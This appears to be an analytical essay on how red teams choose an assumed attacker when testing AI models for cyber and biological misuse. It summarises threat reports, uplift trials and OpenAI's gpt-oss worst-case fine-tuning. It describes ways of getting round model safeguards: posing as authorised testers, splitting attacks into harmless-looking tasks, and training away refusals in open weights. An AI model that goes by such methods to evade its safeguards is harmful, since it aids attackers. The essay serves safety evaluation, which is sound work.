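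OpenAI has seen a similar pattern. The attackers in its October 2025 report mostly added AI to their existing ways of working, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* added that attackers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models for different parts of one operation. A developer that looks only at its own traffic may therefore see a harmless-looking fragment of an attack. OpenAI's latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), covers two propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, that used tactics much older than chatbots, spreading political messages through fake journalists and a fake think tank.

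Google's reports give more reason for concern. In May 2026 Google announced that it had, for the first time, seen an attacker use a "zero-day" exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a finding from Google's most recent update, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. The finding was a system that wrote and launched attacks without any human input. Those attacks used flaws that already had fixes, so the method was old, but victims may have much less time to install the fixes.

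Speed alone can make a big difference. In one theft in Anthropic's September report, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Russian spies in the same report had AI agents test whether security products could detect their malicious software, and automatically rebuild it until the products couldn't. Spies have always modified their tools after being detected, but the delay used to give defenders some time.

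The extortion-software seller gained an ability that was new to him or her, though expert criminals had had it for years. In spring 2026 a lone French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and broke into at least four sites. On the STIX scale, such an attack would suggest that the attacker was at least an "expert". The activist may have been one already, but investigators can no longer infer that from the attack. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind an operation.

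Guru and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the 832 accounts they studied. An attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score (correlation 0.28). The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, partly because more attackers with low or moderate skill used Claude during live break-ins. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

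This makes an attacker's skill a less useful part of a red team's threat profile than it was. Having a junior tester imitate a low-skilled criminal without AI tools is out of date, because it reflects what such criminals could do in 2023.

### The cases nobody sees

A company can report only the misuse it detects, and careful attackers are the hardest to detect. An intelligence service that runs an open-weight model on its own computers will never appear in Anthropic's data. In the cases it disclosed in September, Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, and it credits their safeguards. It would also have found none if attackers had used those models without being detected.

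The company then chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic calls its September cases the most notable and novel it has found, and says they "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues selected their 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because these had left enough detail to classify, so attackers who asked Claude only a few vague questions are probably underrepresented. A red team can't use percentages from such a sample to estimate how common each kind of attacker is.

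Companies also have commercial reasons to publish, because a dramatic case shows that the company is vigilant and its model is powerful. Anthropic ended its November 2025 report by advising security teams to try AI for defence, which it sells. This gives the company a reason to emphasise Claude's successful attacks over the many hours in which Claude may have achieved nothing, though it doesn't make the cases false.

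The attacker's identity is the hardest thing for outsiders to check. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the 2025 spies worked for the Chinese state, but it didn't publish the evidence others would need to reach the same conclusion. In the copying cases, it described the kinds of evidence it had, including account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. Its account of the Russian spies is easier to check, because it released technical traces and Microsoft had already published its own report on one of the methods in July 2026. A red team often doesn't need to know who the attacker was. If it knows that an attacker posed as a security tester and split the work into harmless pieces, it can test for those tactics.

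### Turning a case into a test

In both 2025 campaigns, the attackers claimed to be authorised testers, so a red team should check whether Claude accepts that story and what makes it stop. The spies split their attack into small tasks, so the team should also check whether the company's monitoring can connect requests that look harmless individually. The team would then measure success by how far the testers get before somebody bans them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* cites a review which found that AI red teams rarely work like this. None of the review's 99 papers on AI red-teaming reported a planning stage before the attack, and none of its 69 on traditional cyber red-teaming reported an attack on an AI component.

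A company can't run every test that a threat report suggests, so it needs some idea of which attacks would do the most harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* offers a way to estimate this. One of its nine scenarios involves the ten-person extortion group that breaks in through public websites and devices. For such a scenario, the study multiplies four estimates to get the expected damage per year: how many groups attempt the attack, how often each tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does.

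The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack. Suppose the target is a medium-sized company and the gang has a 30 per cent chance of getting in. Once inside, it has a 50 per cent chance of taking control of important machines, and after that a 60 per cent chance of running its extortion software before anyone stops it. The chance of completing all three steps is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9 per cent. If AI raises the first figure to 40 per cent and the last to 70 per cent, the overall chance becomes 14 per cent. The figures here and in the table are invented to show the arithmetic and are not the study's estimates.

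| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 20 | 24 |
| Attempts per group per year | 15 | 20 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 9% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $54 million | $168 million |

No single figure in the table rises by more than about 56 per cent, yet the expected damage more than triples. In the study's own results, too, none of the four quantities accounted for most of the added risk across the scenarios. A developer that tests only whether its model can find software flaws would therefore miss much of the effect.

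For its real estimates, the study started with the risk from attackers who use little or no AI, based on threat-intelligence data, past cases and expert review. It then estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty in Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking exercises. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the others, language models simulating experts supplied the estimates. Each estimate had a range, and a computer repeatedly drew values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible damage.

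The method also helps in choosing what to test. The study divides attacks into the 14 stages of MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue that Guru and colleagues also used. AI helped most with three stages: getting in, running malicious code, and doing the final damage, such as locking files. A red team could build a copy of a company network and have two groups of similar testers attack it, one with the AI model and one without. The difference in their success at each stage would replace some of the experts' guesswork.

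It couldn't replace all of it. The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they do, than about the chances of success. The language models tended to give lower estimates of AI's effect on those quantities than the human experts did. A test network can show how often an attack works, but not how many gangs will try it. The companies' reports count only the gangs that were caught.

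## The biology novice as the assumed attacker

Red teams can imitate the many hackers AI companies have caught, but those testing for biological weapons risks have far fewer real attackers to copy. They have to assume an attacker, and the skill level they choose largely determines the result. A student who has never grown a cell may need a model to explain each step of a published method and work out why an attempt failed. A virologist already knows all that and might instead want help designing something nobody has made before. A model that greatly helps the student may add nothing for the virologist, so testers who recruited only virologists could wrongly call it safe.

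Developers describe this attacker in very different ways. Zhang collected the descriptions in the safety policies of twelve companies in April 2026. Amazon describes "a non-subject matter expert", and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, describes someone with only introductory biology. Microsoft's policy mentions people with a general science education as well as experts with PhDs. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker at all for this risk.

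### How OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help in creating known threats to novices, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". It reaches "Critical" if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it can do all the laboratory work through connected equipment, without people. OpenAI won't release a High model without strong safeguards, and it promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

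Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its two weapons thresholds, which also guide its plans against theft. The lower threshold covers people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The upper one covers a well-funded team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to develop a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19.

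Neither company now has a separate weapons threshold for states. Anthropic added one in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", but its current policy describes only the team, which a state could employ. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help such programmes.

OpenAI measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, so a new model can reach its High threshold even if it helps no more than last year's model did. Anthropic's baseline for its upper threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

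OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how testers apply these definitions. OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and seldom write down. It therefore tests the model on laboratory problems and compares the model's score with a threshold derived from experts' answers.

| Test for help to novices | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
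|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images (322 questions) | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published methods (108 questions) | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished methods (156 questions) | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI cautiously counts refusals as correct because a model trained to refuse may still be able to answer correctly. Astra passes three of the four tests when refusals count as correct and two when they don't. OpenAI treats the model as High but adds that laboratory studies with people "may ultimately change this conclusion".

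The four tests for the Critical threshold measure Astra's design ability. In one, Astra had to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function, and in another, how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve. Three of the tests use unpublished laboratory data, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Astra fell short on all four, although OpenAI found the tests' thresholds hard to set and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The Critical threshold is about how much the model would help an expert, but none of the tests has an expert use it.

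### Eight weeks in a laboratory

An uplift trial measures the help directly by giving some people the model and others only the internet, then comparing how they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest such trial in a laboratory, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran for Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, half of them in biological fields.

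Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, with the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological help turned off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, including growing cells and assembling pieces of DNA. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The judges didn't know who had used AI.

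Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. That gap was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

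With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they made no difference.

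The charity Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, helped fund the trial, and each had a seat on its advisory board. The funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered their main measure of success before the trial began, which made it harder to choose a convenient one afterwards.

### Novices at a desk

The AI company Scale AI and SecureBio got a much more alarming result from computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy, and alternated between using several AI models and using the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and typically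 did one long task, either with the AI models or with the internet alone. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The reported figure of 4.16 times more accurate (range 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds. The share of correct answers rose about three and a half times, which is still a large effect. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, novices without it 5 per cent and experts without it 22 per cent. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison with them is rougher than the one between the two groups of novices.

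The gain disappeared on one task set, a long virology problem on which the group without AI scored 58 per cent and the group with it scored 53 per cent. Everyone working on that problem had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hardest part, finding the right source, though some refusals by the models and a missing part of the instructions also make the result harder to interpret. If Zhang and colleagues are right, AI helped the novices on other tasks partly by pointing them to the right sources, which an experienced researcher would have known to read.

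Safeguards did little to stop the participants with AI, about 90 per cent of whom gave no sign of having trouble getting past the models' refusals. Later models also vary in how strict they are. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's model refused 66 per cent of high-risk biology requests, while the best performers refuse over 90 per cent.

AI companies' own trials have mostly been small and paper-based. Anthropic tested how well novices using Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 could plan to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that the notable gains contributed to the decision to put Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 protections. They also report that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

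The AI company Reflection ran another small trial for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. They did not know which model they were using. Reflection checked each plan for 14 elements needed to make it work in a laboratory. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans out. Reflection's question was also narrower than the one in OpenAI's framework, because it compared Beam with another AI model rather than with the internet. A new model can help a novice no more than Kimi K3 does and still help far more than anything available in 2021. Reflection has since begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

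### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Participants in both of the larger studies used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the models don't explain the difference. Written tests are easier than laboratory work in some ways, because an expert has already phrased the question in the right terms and made sure that it has an answer. A beginner whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, describe it, and recognise a bad suggestion. Active Site's participants got usable instructions for growing cells, but when they had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups got these requests right about equally often.

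Some of the knowledge is also easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI found it less useful at the end of the trial than in the second week, while those without access grew more confident that it would have helped.

The novices may have used the models badly. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, models working alone often beat novices who had the models' help. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent by itself, while the assisted novices scored 25 per cent. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. But participants who used AI more heavily were no more successful at growing cells, so more use alone would not have closed the gap.

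Another cause is that a participant who answers 50 written questions produces 50 results, while one who spends eight weeks on a chain of laboratory tasks produces only one. Suppose a novice has a 40 per cent chance of completing each of three steps, and AI raises each chance to 50 per cent. The chance of completing all three nearly doubles, from 6.4 to 12.5 per cent. In a trial the size of Active Site's, about ten people would succeed with AI and five without it, a difference that could well be due to chance. A laboratory trial therefore needs far more people than a written one to detect the same benefit, and each of them needs a bench, materials and weeks of pay.

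Neither result should be applied to current models without new trials. Leading models have improved substantially since the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case. They also expect novices to get better at using AI.

### Whether testers have picked the right attacker

People who put the novice first argue that very few people could ever have made a biological weapon, and that if a lack of knowledge stopped the rest, a model that supplies it creates many new potential attackers. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had warned its models would soon be capable of such "novice uplift". Zhang and colleagues make the same argument from their results, and conclude that developers must either show that their models don't make dangerous biology much easier or build considerably stronger safeguards.

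One argument against assuming a novice attacker is that laboratory work is difficult. More than nine in ten of Active Site's participants failed at the core tasks with or without AI, even though they were given the equipment and materials and the work was divided into separate exercises. A real attacker would have to arrange all this in secret. OpenAI also describes access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). An attacker must also intend to cause harm, and a trial with law-abiding volunteers cannot measure how many people would want to do so.

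Trained people have fewer of these problems. They can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, and many already work in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighbouring subjects may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a DNA-copying method over several rounds of real experiments, and the model introduced a new mechanism. Active Site's novices had struggled with a related task.

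Some of the laboratory evidence doesn't support the sceptics. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it without AI. A lack of hands-on skill hardly slows beginners at some tasks, even though it stops them at others.

Whether novices or specialists add more risk depends on how much AI raises a novice's chance of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten million people have a relevant degree, 10,000 are specialists, and one person in a million in either group wants to commit mass murder. That gives ten would-be attackers among the graduates and an average of 0.01 among the specialists. If AI raises each graduate's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.01. Raising each specialist's chance by 50 percentage points adds 0.005,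 or half as much. But if the graduates' chance rises by only 0.01 percentage points, they add 0.001, a fifth of what the specialists add. A trial with 153 people is too small to distinguish a rise of 0.1 percentage points from one of 0.01. Specialists might also do more damage per attack, since OpenAI links its expert threshold to new agents that could kill millions.

The attacker a developer assumes also affects its safeguards. OpenAI described training its models to give the public "high-level insights that support expert understanding" while leaving out the details a novice would need. This compromise is sensible if the attacker is a novice, but the high-level insight may itself be dangerous if the attacker is a trained biologist who lacks one idea.

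Novices are worth including in the tests because there are so many potential attackers among them, but the evidence is thinnest for people between novice and expert, such as a laboratory technician or a chemist moving into biology. Such a person already has the practical skill and perhaps the access, but lacks the knowledge that models supply best. Existing trials have mostly recruited people with too little background. Philosophy graduates and first-time students fall below the "basic relevant technical background" in OpenAI's definition, so a trial that recruits them may understate how much a model would help its assumed attacker.

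### Finding the testers, and keeping the results

Biological tests are hard to staff because few people know both biology and how to attack an AI model. OpenAI found that most experienced red teamers couldn't judge whether an answer about biology was dangerous, while most biologists had no practice in getting round a model's defences. It hired both and paired them up for the most sophisticated tests. The question sets also need specialists. SecureBio recruited 36 experts to establish how well people do on the virology problems, and OpenAI used another 19 PhD scientists for the test on published methods and 12 for the one on unpublished methods.

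Recruiting novices takes work because somebody has to check that they really are novices and can be trusted with the task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes recruitment for a trial that tested an unreleased model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The organisers invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. Registrants answered questions about citizenship, military ties, courses taken and experience with AI, and staff then vetted them all by hand. The organisers ended up with 527 usable red teams.

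To measure what a model can do, rather than what its safeguards let through, testers also need a version with fewer protections, which only the developer can provide. In April 2026, SecureBio, whose staff also work inside Anthropic, had one week to test unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their biology filters off. The model beat every expert score on SecureBio's question sets, but the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive.

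Researchers also have to decide how much to publish. Active Site asked a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts whether it was safe to publish its study. Zhang and colleagues left out operational details and reported only combined results. This makes it harder for other researchers to check whether the tasks were realistic or the grading was too lenient.

A company with enough money can hire most of the biology expertise it needs, but governments classify much of the important knowledge about nuclear weapons. The company's staff may not be allowed to know what a dangerous answer would contain, in which case they can't grade one. OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological risks out of its main categories and plans to raise its safeguards in consultation with the US government, citing "the complexity of classified information handling".

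Anthropic has gone further by letting the government test Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began examining the model in April 2024. Anthropic says it put a version of Claude into a top-secret computing environment so that NNSA specialists could check whether it created nuclear risks. The NNSA later drew up a list of warning signs to look for in conversations, which Anthropic's engineers could use because it was restricted but not classified. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories to build a classifier that told worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 per cent accuracy in early tests.

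Anthropic could choose its own contractor for most other tests, but it could not have replaced the NNSA with one. It also has little means of checking the agency's judgement. People without a clearance would find it hard to tell if the NNSA missed a dangerous line of questioning or was too strict about harmless physics. Readers of Anthropic's announcement are even less able to judge the test, because the questions and answers that would show its quality are the ones the government has most reason to keep secret.

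## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the attacker who can retrain the model

Anthropic can screen conversations for nuclear risks because Claude runs on servers that the company or its partners control. A developer that publishes its model weights loses this control, as it would if someone stole them, but publication gives everyone access at once.

A prankster and a foreign intelligence service can both download the whole model, so attackers no longer differ in access, only in what they can do with the model. Filters and account bans no longer count as safeguards, because the attacker runs the model unobserved. The attacker can also train away the refusals that the model learned in training.

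Developers of open-weight models had often tested only whether the released model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI criticised this practice in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), because a determined attacker will alter the model before using it. OpenAI was about to release an open-weight model itself, and the researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it.

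### Retraining gpt-oss for harm

OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller needs as little as 16 gigabytes. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a nearly finished version of the larger model for harm, meaning they trained it further on a narrow set of tasks.

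OpenAI imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker can do a lot of extra training on an existing model but can't build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch, probably more for lack of expertise than money. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, not counting any earlier experiments.

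To imitate the most sophisticated attackers, the team used OpenAI's own best methods of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its performance on general science questions stayed about the same.

OpenAI then trained separate versions of gpt-oss for biology and hacking. It left out the third risk it tracks, AI systems that speed up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold for it. For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while it worked and to find errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted into laboratory methods. For hacking, it used 264 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to break into a system or decode a file to find hidden text.

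Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of o3 and three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, the lower of its two thresholds for dangerous abilities.

Retraining clearly improved the model's performance in biology. On long questions about creating a biological threat, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline. The retrained model scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit knowledge but below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory methods. In tests with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access.

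Retraining made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Its score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals gained nothing. Most of the model's failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching a private copy of some software for flaws can fail that many times without being noticed, but one trying to stay hidden in a live network probably can't.

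OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so the release might add slightly to the biological capability that was freely available but would not advance it significantly. OpenAI released both models on 5 August 2025 but did not release the retrained versions.

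The study may have underestimated what a real attacker could do. The training sets were fairly small, the hacking exercises included no real unpublished flaws, and the tools were basic. The team also did not put back the dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. On the other hand, the team compared a retrained gpt-oss with Chinese models that nobody had retrained, which probably made the release look like a bigger advance than it was.

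### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, the nonprofit evaluator METR, and Daniel Kang, who has co-written papers on AI agents that exploit software flaws. They received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, results from a rehearsal on the older o4-mini model, and an hour to question the researchers. SecureBio also tested the retrained gpt-oss.

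Together the reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. It added training data on faulty laboratory methods, clarified its assumptions about attackers with few resources, and reported refusals separately from failures due to lack of ability. It also introduced a test based on methods that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that could not be found online.

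OpenAI explained why it declined the other three urgent recommendations. One was to let the model attempt every task several times and keep the best attempt. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected it to add little on the others. Another was to drop ProtocolQA, a test on errors in published laboratory methods, from the criteria for High because it reflects real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.

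The third was to count closed models' refusals as failures and see how far an open model could supply the missing answers. OpenAI replied that this would reveal little because closed models rarely refuse its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. That describes the tests fairly, but it also means they can't measure one of the main things an open release adds, which is answers that a closed model would refuse to give.

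METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and published its own account of the review (METR, 2025). OpenAI had limited the reviewers to suggestions about drawing out the model's abilities or adding tests, and each suggestion had to be feasible within 14 working days. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or consider whether OpenAI should release it. It counted five of its six urgent requests as fulfilled and the sixth, a request for clear criteria for the High threshold, as only partly addressed.

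The missing criteria matter because o3, the model the study used for comparison, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. OpenAI first said that it decides holistically, then that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds". It did not tell METR what they were or how it had justified and registered them. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge how close the retrained gpt-oss had come to High. OpenAI's later decisions don't clarify the rule, since it treats GPT-6 Astra as High even though that model also falls short of the expert threshold on ProtocolQA.

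METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR didn't change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one. Readers know that the two versions differed on something relevant to the thresholds, but not what.

Once the weights were public, other researchers could retrain gpt-oss and check the results themselves, which they can't do with OpenAI's closed models. But they would lack OpenAI's training methods and some of its data, and anything alarming they found would come too late to stop the release.

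### Six attributes of an attacker

OpenAI described its attacker in a few sentences, which is more than most developers do. In June 2026, Zhang proposed a standard form for such descriptions, mainly for open-weight releases. It rates an attacker on six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The table gives the range of each attribute and Zhang's ratings for two invented attackers, a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology and a small criminal group that hacks for money.

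| Attribute | Lowest and highest tiers | Graduate researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication: skill in using and altering AI models | Types prompts into a chatbot; makes breakthroughs in the field | Runs a model on own machines | Builds automated workflows around models |
| Prior domain knowledge: expertise in the harmful subject, without AI | None; complete mastery | Some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Knows the concepts, can follow instructions |
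| Organisational capacity: how people divide and coordinate the work | One to four people doing everything; an institution of 100 or more | Works alone | Five people with an informal leader |
| Operational infrastructure: equipment and facilities already available | Public resources; large permanent facilities | A shared university laboratory | Purpose-built systems under its own control |
| Financial capacity: money for buying more | Under $1,000; over $10 million | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
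| Time horizon: duration of the effort, including preparation | Under a day; over six months | One to six months | One day to one week |

To test for the researcher, testers should recruit experts, such as postdoctoral scientists, because a novice would need help with things this attacker already knows. Zhang suggests measuring whether the model helps these experts plan a long project and deal with practical obstacles. Testers could also give the model the steps that the attacker could do unaided, so that it doesn't fail on a step the attacker wouldn't have asked for help with.

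The criminals know less about their targets and want to be paid soon. The test for them should measure how much the model speeds up research on a victim, and whether it lets them use attack methods that would normally be beyond them. Several testers would work together in continuous sessions over a few days. They could also make many attempts, so a score based on the model's first answer would understate the danger. Describing both attackers as "moderately capable" might lead someone to give them the same test.

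The tiers are hard to apply. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience with AI beyond ordinary chatbots, which fits the lowest tier better than the second. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but their tier is for attackers who own and control it. If the designer of the scale has trouble placing two imaginary attackers, different companies will probably rate the same attacker differently. The form also leaves out motive and willingness to risk being caught, which both affect what an attacker will attempt.

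On the form, the attacker that Wallace and colleagues assumed in OpenAI's study belongs in the fourth of five tiers for technical sophistication, because it can alter the model's weights, and in the fourth tier for money ($1 million to $10 million). They didn't specify how many people the attacker has or how long those people work, which the form also covers.

Neither of Zhang's two attackers is rated as able to retrain a model, but with open weights they may not need to. People have published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, and the researcher could download one. Zhang proposes matching the testers' methods to the attacker's technical skill. For open-weight models this would be too lenient, because a novice can use a model that an expert has modified. Even a test that imitates the researcher should therefore start with an uncensored model.

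### The open-weight models of 2026

The strongest open-weight models now come mostly from China. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) reported in October that the model had overtaken Xiaomi's and DeepSeek's models, as well as GPT-6 Astra, on a general index of AI ability. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology. A good general score doesn't prove that Kimi K3.1 Pro would reach the same level in biology, but the scenario OpenAI investigated in 2025 is now much more plausible.

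None of the Chinese developers appears to have published a study like OpenAI's, in which staff retrained the model as an attacker would and outsiders reviewed the method. Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not said publicly which attackers they have in mind.

They have taken some precautions, however. Z.ai, another Chinese company, delayed the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results on its own test of exploiting real flaws:

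| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which shows that the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. An attacker with a collection of hacking exercises could try to train the missing ability back in, and Moonshot's figures don't show how much that would cost. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check the figures when Moonshot announced them, because the weights were not due until 4 November.

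Governments have done some of the testing instead. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, after Moonshot put it online but before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The network had no active defenders, and K3 started with a foothold inside it.

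K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so the testers did not need to remove its refusals. They also reported no attempt to improve its hacking through further training. Their results therefore describe an attacker who downloads K3 and uses it unmodified.

### Whether the assumed attacker is too strong

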